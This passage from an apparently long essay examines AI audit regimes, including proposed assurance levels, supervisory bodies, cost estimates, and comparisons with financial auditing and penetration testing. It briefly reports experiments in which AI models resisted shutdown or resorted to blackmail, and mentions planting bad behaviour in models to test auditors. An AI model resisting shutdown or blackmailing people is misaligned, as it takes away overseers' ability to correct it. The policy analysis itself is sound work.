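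These results are better explained by customers who only want a certificate than by a market for lemons, in which an influx of superficial sellers drives out the careful ones. Existing audit firms grew on average, and companies that wanted a famous firm knew which firms were famous and could still hire one. If this explanation is right, a mandate can add a cheap tier without destroying the expensive one, and the supervisor's job is to improve the quality of the cheap tier.

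### A supervised profession for AI

The most detailed plan for doing this in AI is *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The level describes the auditor's confidence in her conclusion, so she could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards were very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What she could still miss |
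|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; a partial view of the system's workings, internal records and staff interviews | The developer's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas she didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
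| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | The developer has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

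Brundage and colleagues guess, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the few leading developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

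At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the developer tells her on trust. At level 2, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. For example, she repeats a sample of the developer's evaluations, asks staff whether they follow the written rules, and checks that the model she is testing is the one customers use. The higher levels also widen the audit from one system to the whole company. An audit of only the developer's best-known product could correctly find it well controlled, but would mislead readers about the company if a riskier, less restricted model were running internally.

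Labels like these could at least show customers who can't judge tests that a level 1 audit is shallow. For customers who only want a certificate, a government could require a higher level. But someone has to check that an auditor who claims level 2 has done the work that level requires.

To supervise AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of US public companies. It would set minimum standards, subject to government approval, and check whether auditors met them, for example by giving a second auditor the same access and having her repeat the work. It could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete for experts with the firms it supervises. Several governments would appoint its board, and many members would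 come from outside both AI and auditing, to stop any one government or industry from capturing it.

Accreditation would start with a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and add endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. People without credentials could still do technical work on an audit team. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to recruit academics this way, since many already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. The supervisor would need some control over the credentials, or the training bodies could compete by making their courses easier, as Faveri and colleagues fear.

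Brundage and colleagues think checkbox auditing remains a danger even under supervision. If standards are too rigid, auditors tick boxes and miss the real risks, and if they are too loose, developers shop for favorable opinions. Standards also tend to take years to change, while AI changes within months. The proposed remedy is to keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that PCAOB inspectors keep finding box-checking at the firms they supervise. They also warn that requiring more audits than the field can supply encourages corner-cutting. This qualifies the argument about guaranteed demand, because a young profession could develop bad habits if a mandate arrives too fast.

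The paper's appendix draws on both older industries. Penetration testing suggests that AI audits should include real attempts to defeat a developer's safeguards, since attackers look for gaps that a checklist wouldn't reveal. An easy break-in shows that the defenses are weak, but if a team imitating a foreign government's hackers fails, the real hackers might still succeed. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can routinely examine very sensitive records, and it provides the principle that an auditor's duty to the public comes before her duty to the client. But financial auditors have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, so Brundage and colleagues say that an AI audit should either state openly that it doesn't cover some kinds of deception or get unusually deep access. Levels 1 and 2 roughly take the first approach, and levels 3 and 4 take the second.

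Very little of this profession exists yet. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of documents on audits of whole AI systems, found that more than half didn't specify a role for the auditor. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that the audits are more like evaluations than formal audits, partly because auditors have no settled standard to follow.

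### Public testers and standards boards

A government could also do some of the testing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American. Public bodies were more involved where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, where people understood the risks poorly, and where checking a company's claims was expensive or required sensitive information. In aviation, officials help to design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

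Stein and colleagues would divide AI audits the same way. Public bodies would take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, and that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision would examine how developers are run, do most of the security audits, and run standardized tests that need only ordinary access to the model. This division is attractive partly because a developer can't shop around for a more lenient government, at least within one country, so competition on leniency would mostly affect the lower-stakes tests.

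The drawback is that this requires a large public staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen gathering evidence on a single threat. They scaled other agencies' staff to the revenue of the AI industry, then about $25 billion. Aviation's ratio of staff to revenue would give 600 to 900 people, and the ratio for medical devices would give 100 to 200. They call this a rough first estimate, and revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits an industry needs.

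The study also describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it. Regulators can be less involved than they appear. Brundage and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator delegated so much certification that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with who writes the standards. They want a permanent board that keeps revising them, as the US Financial Accounting Standards Board does when a new accounting problem comes up. Their example is ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to process images. A safety standard written for the original would have missed much of what the later versions could do. A fixed test also loses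 its value once developers know the questions, because they can train a model on them.

Manheim and colleagues also insist that developers must be able to fail an audit. If a financial auditor catches managers lying about one figure, correcting that figure doesn't make the others trustworthy. Similarly, they want an AI auditor to report a dangerous flaw even if the developer fixes it before release, because the flaw is evidence about how the developer works. Brundage and colleagues are less strict, expecting auditors to work with developers and give them a chance to fix problems before anyone publishes the results.

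The board's powers are less clear. Manheim and colleagues say at one point that an audit should establish facts and leave the requirements to lawmakers, and at another that standard-setters should define tests a model must pass before development or release can continue. They leave developers, auditors and governments to settle how to fund the board and whether it should accredit auditors. The board would also have to take sides in disputes among experts. A standard for bias audits, for example, would have to address the disagreement Lam and colleagues mention over how to define fairness mathematically. A board that only published standards wouldn't know whether auditors followed them, so it would probably need something like the auditor of auditors alongside it.

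### How financial regulators raised the floor for penetration tests

Regulators have tried to raise the minimum standard for one kind of penetration test. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which testers find out who is likely to attack a particular bank and imitate those attackers. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a similar framework that national authorities could choose to adopt. The EU then made this kind of test compulsory for selected financial firms through its Digital Operational Resilience Act.

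Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022) requires selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers mimic real attackers on a firm's critical live systems. Firms must have such a test at least every three years, unless the authorities change the interval. Under Article 27, testers must have specific expertise in attacks of this kind, hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and provide independent assurance that they manage the test's risks properly.

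The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows TIBER-EU closely, sets more detailed rules. At a bank, for instance, specialists typically spend about four weeks studying it and its likely attackers. The testers then get at least 12 weeks to attack. Almost nobody at the bank knows about the test, because staff who expected an attack would be unusually alert. If the testers get stuck, the few who know can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that strong outer defences don't leave the systems behind them untested. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders replay the attack together.

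The card industry's yearly test is much lighter and narrower. The European Commission calls conventional penetration tests useful but says they often examine a single system in isolation, whereas a real attacker can also exploit people and procedures.

The biggest difference may be that an official is involved throughout. The bank chooses which of its important functions to test, but the authority's test managers check the key documents and the choice of testers, and they follow each phase. The cloud provider in Michel's account, which had its whole service judged on two internet addresses, would have needed an official's approval for that scope before the test began. Afterward, Article 26 requires the bank to give the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority then confirms that the test met the requirements, but not that the bank is secure.

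The rules are also meant to avoid punishing firms for what testers find, a problem British clients had complained of under the CHECK scheme. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, since the test is meant for learning. This probably helps only a little, because the bank's supervisors still see the results and the test managers help to interpret them.

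This kind of testing depends on a small supply of very good testers. The Commission wants it only for firms whose importance and technical maturity justify it. A firm that can show no fully qualified provider is available may use a less qualified one, provided it manages the extra risk and the authority reviews the choice. The exception is sensible, but it lowers the minimum qualifications when experts are scarce, which is also when a new mandate is most likely to strain the market.

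### What a supervisor has to see

A supervisor who only reads certificates can't reliably tell a careful test from a superficial one, because both can earn the same certificate. She needs the records of the work, including failed attempts. Auditors may not volunteer these. Most of the British testing firms that Knowles and colleagues interviewed withheld the details of their attacks even from their own clients. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to have a right to auditors' information as well as developers', and cite Enron's auditors, who learned a lot from inside access and withheld it.

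Records can prove that an evaluator ran the tests she described, but they may not show whether she tried hard enough. Suppose she gives a model 50 attempts to break into a mock network and it fails every time. A more skilled evaluator with better tools might have got it to succeed ten times. The supervisor can find that out only by having someone more skilled repeat the test on the same model. A financial inspector can usually go back to last year's invoices, but AI developers change their models and settings all the time, so they would have to preserve the version that the evaluator tested.

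How many audits a supervisor must repeat depends on how good she is at spotting bad ones. In the invented example from the previous section, a tester with ten clients a year would stay honest only if the chance of exposure was more than 6.25%. If the supervisor repeats one audit in ten and recognizes superficial work 70% of the time, the chance is 7%, which is just enough. If she recognizes it half the time, the chance is 5% and the tester gains by cheating. A tester with one client a year would stay honest only if the chance was more than 62.5%, so even at the 70% rate the supervisor would have to repeat about nine audits in ten.

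Auditors of the most capable models may be more like the tester with one client. Brundage and colleagues observe that with so few developers, an auditor could struggle to keep each client below 10% or 15% of her income, the levels other professions use as a warning sign. Losing a client would therefore hurt her more, but the small number of developers might also make it affordable to check every audit.

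The supervisor also has to know what the audit left out. In a threat-led test, officials see the proposed scope in advance and know roughly what systems a bank has. An AI developer could have a model that no outsider has heard of. Finding it would require reliable records of how the developer used its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues don't expect auditors to have in full until level 3. Until then, a supervisor who confirms that an audit covered everything in the contract still can't be sure that nothing dangerous was left out.

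Supervisors learn from failures too, and in AI the most important ones may be very rare. A bankruptcy can expose a bad financial audit within a few years. A threat-led test gives quicker feedback, since it shows whether the testers reached their target and whether the defenders noticed them. But if an evaluator wrongly clears a model of some catastrophic ability, years could pass before anyone finds out. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would catch careless auditors, though auditors trained in the same methods could all miss the same thing. A supervisor could also plant a dangerous behavior in a model and see which auditors find it.

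All of this takes expertise. Brundage and colleagues warn that regulators who don't understand what they oversee can become "rubber stamps" for the companies. Stein and colleagues found that more than 70% of the people on the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams are technical specialists, because the agency assesses complicated products itself. They think a body supervising private auditors can use more generalists, who check the auditors and their procedures. That should work where following the procedure is good evidence of a good audit. But in AI evaluation the main doubt is often whether the evaluator was skilled enough to bring out what the model can do, and to judge that, a supervisor may need the skill to run the evaluation herself.

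## The view that evaluation draws effort from more important work

Some critics would object to the amount of testing even if supervisors ensured that every test was good, because they think the people, money and attention it takes up would be better used on other work. Haroon Meer raised this objection to penetration testing in the 2011 talk that also compared it to a market for lemons. In the slides that Thinkst published, Meer sets aside incompetent testers and tests limited to a couple of addresses, and argues that even a good test with a sensible scope probably shouldn't be a company's first thought when it wants to become more secure.

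### Better tests of the same networks

Meer asked friends in the industry how many good zero-days an attacker would need to get from the internet to a typical client's most valuable data. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Meer had guessed three, but almost everyone else said one, even for clients who had been buying penetration tests for years. Meer estimated that a zero-day cost around $5,000 to $10,000, although one had sold to the US government for $50,000. A company could therefore spend millions on security and still lose its most valuable data to an attacker with a modest budget.

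Testers couldn't easily fix this by using zero-days themselves. Creating one took about 450 hours, by an estimate Meer cites, far too long for an ordinary test. A tester who already had one could show only where that flaw led, and a real attacker might have a different one. Meer thought testers should instead ask how a company could survive such a flaw. For example, a chief executive could browse the web on a separate device, so that a flaw in the browser wouldn't expose the company's files even if nobody had found it beforehand.

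Meanwhile, testers kept getting better at testing. Between 2002 and 2008, Meer and colleagues built a series of ingenious tools for smuggling data out of a network through its database. Meer compares this progress to being sent to drain a swamp and getting so good at fighting alligators that you forget about the swamp.

Meer called the problem a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve, although a very different one would be better. Each new tool improved penetration testing a little without changing the basic approach. Customers understood the service and had budgeted for it, so a firm that gave it up to try something else would probably have lost money at first. Meer proposed a "reset", in which the industry would start again from a different idea and see whether it led to better results.

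The poll of friends was informal, and Meer didn't compare companies that bought tests with similar companies that redesigned their networks. The poll is evidence that testing hadn't made networks secure, but not that the alternatives would have. Meer's most developed proposal was also a new kind of test. The tester would get five cards and could play one to take over a machine, as if she had a zero-day for it. The client would learn how much damage an attacker could do after getting in, whichever flaw the attacker used. If that worked, testers could do some of the more important work without leaving their industry.

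SensePost liked the cards and suggested adding others, such as a dishonest system administrator or a break-in at a supplier. But it denied that firms sold testing as the solution to insecurity. It compared a penetration test to a cholesterol test, which shows a patient's risk of a heart attack and, later, whether the treatment is working. It also proposed that client and tester list everything that could go wrong, rank the dangers, and test the most important ones first.

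The cholesterol comparison works only if the patient can still afford the treatment. A company that spends its whole security budget on a yearly penetration test and fixing the holes the tester used may never redesign its network.

### What happens when only one task earns a reward

Meer noticed that penetration testers always have a result to show the customer. The people who run a company's alarms may never catch a zero-day attack, and a well-designed network produces no dramatic report. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how this difference can pull effort toward work that is easier to measure.

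Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. A bonus therefore affects how a worker divides her effort as well as how hard she works.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week running AI evaluations and 20 hours looking for new ways to make models safe. She gets a fixed salary and does both kinds of work because she cares about them. A funder who can count evaluations but can't judge the other research offers her a bonus for each evaluation she completes. She now works 46 hours a week instead of 40. She spends 32 of them on evaluations and, because she is more tired, cuts her other research to 14.

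| | Evaluation | Other research | Value if other research is worth $300 an hour | Value if it is worth $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 hours | 20 hours | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| With bonus | 32 hours | 14 hours | $7,400 | $5,300 |

The last two columns assume that an hour of evaluation is worth $100 and leave out the cost of the bonus. In both cases, the funder sees only that the number of evaluations rises by 60%. But if the other research is worth $300 an hour, the funder has paid a bonus for work that is worth less in total.

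In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for the measured task is

(*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The second bracket is always positive, so the bonus is smaller when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) and the measurement is noisy (*σ*²). The first bracket determines whether to pay a bonus at all. In the example, *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half because every two extra hours of evaluation displace one hour of other research, so a bonus is worth paying only if an hour of other research is worth less than two hours of evaluation.

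The harmful result depends on *C*₁₂ being positive, which means that the two tasks compete for the same effort. If *C*₁₂ were zero, the bonus would not affect the other research. If it were negative, running evaluations would make the other research easier, perhaps because the researcher learned how models fail. With *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ at minus one half, the same 12 extra hours of evaluation would lead to six more hours of other research. Much of the disagreement about AI evaluation is about whether *C*₁₂ is positive or negative.

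For tasks that do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer put the easily measured ones into one job and the others into another, and pay strong bonuses only in the first. For AI, that might mean specialist evaluation firms paid by the test and separate research institutes with steady funding. But the employer in their model decides who does which job, whereas researchers choose where to work. They may still leave the institutes if evaluation firms pay much better.

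Donors can also reward evaluation work. A forum post called *What’s the deal with evals* says funders seem "particularly enchanted with evals", and suggests that one attraction is having measurements to show policymakers. This is one person's impression, but it fits the model, since a donor can see a finished evaluation more easily than progress on a problem nobody knows how to solve.

### The charge that evaluators should have been campaigning

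Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, published in early 2026, he argues that evaluating the most powerful models is harmful and that it may be right to stop. He criticizes METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, partly because he thinks they depend too much on the developers they test. Two of his other arguments would apply even to a completely independent evaluator.

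One of Alfour's arguments is that evaluations need rules that don't exist. In its published account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk, Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and would require action when an evaluation found something worrying. Alfour replies that there is "no such regulation", and that as far as he knows no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. He concludes that finding dangerous capabilities isn't worth much until the law bans them. He also believes that evaluation has drawn attention and resources away from winning such a law.

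His other argument is about the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Alfour therefore thinks developers should have to stop until they can prove that their research won't kill everyone. With evaluation, development continues unless somebody outside the company shows that a particular model is dangerous. The difference matters most when a test finds nothing. The British institute says its evaluations aren't comprehensive and don't aim to label any system "safe", but the developer can still release the model, whereas Alfour would make it wait until it had proof.

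Commenters on the article disputed the claim that no rules call for evaluations. One listed laws in the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Texas, and said that evaluators had often helped pass them. Another pointed to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which calls for outside evaluations of the most serious risks. These examples answer that claim, but they are a weaker answer to Apollo's other assumption, because a law can require a test without specifying what must happen if the result is bad.

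Other commenters thought Alfour had the order wrong. Lawmakers find it hard to pass a rule if nobody knows how to carry it out. They could create an agency with broad powers and let it fill in the details, but that takes more political will, and the agency might make little progress. If evaluators and their methods already exist, a law only has to make voluntary testing compulsory.

The history of American auditing gives this reply some support. The spread of voluntary audits helped accountants make their case to Congress in 1933, but it also meant that the early mandates mostly wrote existing practice into law. If AI developers readily accept a testing law because it requires what they already do, the law may not restrain them much.

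Even a reversed burden of proof would require tests. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an earlier forum post, agrees with Alfour about who should bear that burden and says companies should develop the tests that could prove their models safe. It adds that nobody can yet say concretely what such proof would look like. Today's evaluators may be helping to work that out, although a method that exposes dangerous abilities well won't necessarily be good at proving that a model has none.

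One commenter compared AI to medicines. American companies could once sell whatever drugs they liked, and the government did not require them to prove that a drug was both safe and effective until 1962. The commenter thought the requirement took both public outcry over a disaster and the groundwork laid by earlier, weaker rules. Alfour would presumably answer that people might not survive an AI disaster to pass a stricter law.

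### Whether the campaigning was really lost

To show that evaluation displaced campaigning, Alfour would need some idea of what the evaluators and their funders would have done instead, but he doesn't estimate how many would have become campaigners. Someone good at building mock networks may be a poor lobbyist, or may not want to be one. Money is easier to redirect, because a donor can fund either kind of work, and Alfour asks donors to consider ControlAI. This gives him an interest in the outcome, as the evaluators also have.

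Alfour's evidence is mostly that evaluation organizations rarely mention extinction. He reports that a Google search for "extinction" finds no results on the British institute's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. He thinks evaluation suits people who worry about extinction but don't want to say so publicly. That may be true, but someone who avoids the subject in an evaluation job might also have avoided a job that mainly involved talking about it.

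It is also unclear how much the extra campaigning would have achieved. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Alfour argues that most politicians have never heard about superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that telling them plainly works better than cautious persuasion. According to the discussion under the article, more than 150 British representatives have been briefed, the House of Lords has held two debates, and 35 members of Parliament have signed ControlAI's statement. One commenter didn't accept the signatures as good evidence that the approach was working. Signatures show that a campaign has reached people, but a politician can sign a statement without voting for a ban.

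Campaigners also use test results. Alfour says ControlAI now tends to cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which models resisted shutdown, and by Anthropic, in which models resorted to blackmail. He considers the experts' warning about extinction more useful than either. Even so, if testing supplies material for campaigns, the two are not entirely in competition.

In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that people start evaluations just because they feel something must be done. If they don't know what action a result should trigger, Ngo thinks working that out is often more valuable than building the test, and often nobody else will do it. Ngo expects demonstrations, new models and visible accidents to prompt more action than evaluations do, but still supports funding talented people to work on evaluations.

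Some of the harm might come from the results themselves. One commenter on Alfour's article argued that telling people a model can't yet cause a catastrophe makes them complacent, even when it is true, but admitted that the risk of complacency is a poor basis for deciding what to tell them. An evaluator who published only frightening results would soon lose people's trust, and her results would then be less useful.

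In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht is more worried about alarming results that lead to no action. When a company publishes a worrying finding and releases the model anyway, people get used to ignoring such findings. If no harm follows, opponents of regulation can cite that warning to dismiss the next one. Leicht concludes that more evaluation without consequences "might make things worse". Unlike Alfour, Leicht calls evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy and thinks that rules without them would be crude and easy to attack. Leicht proposes that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release, and state whether the concern is this model or a later one. A separate body could make the recommendation, so that evaluators would not have to make a decision that goes beyond their measurements.

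### Research on alignment

Alfour wants evaluators to become campaigners. Another complaint is that evaluators should work on alignment instead, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. The two complaints conflict, because a researcher who leaves evaluation to lobby politicians adds nothing to alignment research.

Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA: almost nobody is working on alignment*, say that very few people work on making superintelligent AI share human values or follow human instructions. They list the Alignment Research Center and some scattered individuals, and say a new organization called Sequent probably does this work too. They describe much of the rest of the field's work as indirect, including capability evaluations, risk assessments and policy. They don't say this is a mistake, and they don't work on alignment themselves.

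A commenter in the discussion of *PSA* counts "a few hundred people" doing direct alignment work. This count differs from others mainly because it includes research on today's models, such as finding ways to supervise them, studying how they work inside, and provoking them into bad behavior. The commenter includes this research because they expect many of the lessons to carry over to stronger models. Another participant doubted that improving the instructions given to current models has much to do with aligning superintelligence.

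The commenter also thinks it plausible that better scientific understanding and better measurement tools are "most of the action" in alignment. Researchers might, for instance, deliberately build a model with bad aims and see which methods detect or correct them. If the commenter is right, *C*₁₂ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would be negative, and paying for better measurement could increase progress on alignment. This argument is more convincing for a new test that reveals how a model's aims formed than for routine repetition of a standard test before a product release, and a mandate would probably pay mostly for repetition.

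Few people work on alignment, but that doesn't show that evaluation drew them away. There may be so few because the problem is hard to make progress on, or because funders can't tell which approaches are promising. Moving evaluators into alignment also might not help much. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical essay, claims that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easier to work on, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Its author expects most of the field to disagree. But if the claim is right, alignment research has its own version of Meer's local optimum, and many former evaluators would end up choosing the same easier problems.

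### Unused talent

All of these complaints assume that the people who do evaluations would otherwise be doing something more useful. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, argued that many of them would otherwise not be working on AI safety at all. Hobbhahn thought Apollo's capable applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organizations. Other employers and training programs were also turning away people who seemed good enough, and some of those people might take jobs making AI more powerful instead. Hobbhahn therefore put the opportunity cost of new safety organizations close to zero, even if more than half of them failed.

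Hobbhahn, writing about AI safety organizations in general and not just evaluators, guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within about a month, and the higher one counted those who could do so within six months with decent mentoring. Hobbhahn admitted having no solid method for the estimate and being biased, having just founded such an organization.

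If Hobbhahn was right, an evaluator could hire ten people whom everyone else had rejected, and no other project would lose anyone. But Hobbhahn also reported that employers were rejecting good applicants because the employers lacked money or experienced mentors, and a new evaluator needs both. Suppose six experienced researchers can each train four newcomers in alignment work. If an evaluator hires two of the six, the remaining four can train only 16 newcomers instead of 24, however many applicants are waiting.

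Hobbhahn answered that the supply of mentors can grow. Fairly junior people can learn to lead a small team, but they get the chance only if somebody creates more teams. Newcomers can begin by repeating or extending other people's work before they have ideas of their own. Evaluation may suit this approach, since Ngo calls it an unusually easy kind of research to start. But Ngo also warns that it is hard to do well and that a few evaluations are likely to be far better than the rest, so teams of beginners might produce many tests but few good ones.

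The field has grown since Hobbhahn wrote. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical AI safety organizations has been rising by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. At that rate the staff would take about 12 years to grow tenfold, but Hobbhahn wanted that much growth every two years. A slowly growing field can still take in newcomers, but a mandate that suddenly required many more evaluations would have to rely more on people who already had the skills.

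## Whether required tests find less

One way to judge a test is to hide known flaws in a system, pay for the test and count how many flaws it finds. This is more direct than arguing from experience, as most critics of required testing do, or from how a supervised system should work, as most of its defenders do. Researchers have used this method on the payment-card industry's vulnerability scans. The nearest equivalent for financial audits is inspection, in which a regulator's staff reread the auditor's files and decide whether the auditor did enough work.

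### Thirty-five flaws in a web shop

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop using software that real merchants use, and added 35 security flaws. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29, and a shop has to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The other six concerned how the shop stored card numbers and passwords, which nobody can see from outside.

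The researchers then ordered scans from six services, each of which first scanned the shop with all the flaws in place. They fixed only what the service told them to fix, ordered another scan, and got their certificate. Then they counted the remaining flaws. This count reflects both how many flaws a scanner can find and how many of those the customer has to repair.

| Price per year | On the card industry's approved list | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
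|---|---|---|---|
| $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified a shop that still had major flaws, such as sending login details over an unencrypted connection.

Price was a poor guide to quality. The $495 service ran its scans on the $2,995 service's equipment, so one customer could pay six times as much as another for the same result. The $250 service found almost as much as either. Six services are too few to establish a general pattern, but customers would struggle to judge quality in other ways, because some vendors' terms forbid anyone to publish a comparison. Rahaman and colleagues withheld the services' names for that reason. A shop owner who reads the study learns that one scanner was much better than the rest but can't find out which, and a market for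 lemons depends on buyers being unable to tell good products from bad.

The scanners had missed some of the remaining flaws. Two login pages passed whatever a visitor typed straight to the database, the same kind of flaw that the penetration tester used against the shop chain. None of the six scanners found the flaw on either page, although each sent the shop between 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The best scanner also raised a false alarm about this kind of attack on the shop's currency menu, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate.

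Other flaws remained because services let them pass after finding them. All six services noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet. Under the card industry's guidelines, a shop should fail for that, but four of the six certified it anyway.

The mandate probably doesn't explain most of the missed flaws. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general-purpose web scanners, which don't offer certificates, on seven flaws that the card-industry services had missed. The two commercial scanners found none of them. One free scanner found the unencrypted login, and the other found one of the two database flaws. These flaws are hard for software to detect from outside. Letting a known flaw pass is more suspicious, because a customer who only wants the certificate would welcome it, but the study has no evidence about the vendors' motives.

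The approved list is itself a form of supervision. To get on it, a vendor pays a fee, and the card industry supervises a trial of its scanner on a test site. The trial can show what the scanner can find, but it might not catch a vendor who finds a flaw and lets a paying customer leave it unfixed.

Rahaman and colleagues say in the abstract that none of the six services fully complied with the scanning guidelines, but in the body they say that five didn't. The exception is presumably the $2,190 service, which required repairs for everything it found but missed several flaws it should have caught.

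### Checking real shops

In spring 2019 the same researchers checked 1,203 real websites that take card payments. They couldn't attack strangers' sites, so they looked only for 17 flaws that a few ordinary requests can reveal. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have made them fail, and 43% had two or more. The share with at least one was 82% among sites from the 500 most visited websites and 95% among those from the bottom of the top million.

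One flaw accounts for much of the 86% figure. On 63% of the sites, pages loaded outside scripts without checking whether anyone had altered them. To exploit this, an attacker must first tamper with the script, and five of the six services in the experiment didn't detect the flaw. More obvious failures were less common. About 14% of the sites didn't force visitors onto an encrypted connection, and 5% left a database port open to the internet.

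Rahaman and colleagues didn't see the certificates for these sites, but assumed that most had passed a scan because banks require one. They suggest that some banks may not read the reports that merchants send them. The survey didn't include websites that take no cards, so it can't show whether the mandate made shops safer or less safe.

Neither part of the study covers penetration tests, which are supposed to find the kind of flaw the scanners missed. But for most small merchants, the scan is the only outside check.

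### What inspectors find in audits

PCAOB inspectors can check an auditor's work by reading her working papers, though nobody plants errors in a company's accounts to see whether she notices. Under the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, they inspect a firm every year if it has more than 100 public-company clients, and at least every three years otherwise. The inspectors choose which completed audits to review, without the firm's input. They concentrate on the riskiest parts of each audit, interview the audit team and give the firm a chance to respond. The most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed her opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it.

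Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

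The combined rate for the first four firms, the "Big Four", fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. Some of this drop reversed an earlier rise, because their rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms do much worse. The rate across all the firms the PCAOB inspected was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, by its own report. It was 61% in 2024 among the small firms that belong to no global network and that the PCAOB inspects only every three years. Auditors of brokerages, which the PCAOB inspects separately, had a rate of 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

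Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so these rates don't describe the typical audit. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), inspectors picked 48 of the 64 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to study particular topics. The proportions were similar in the previous two years. Over all three years, 39 of the 139 audits picked for risk were deficient (28%), compared with four of the other 48 (8%). Those 48 are a small sample from one firm, and not all of them were random, but the gap suggests that the published rates considerably overstate how often an ordinary audit by a large firm is deficient.

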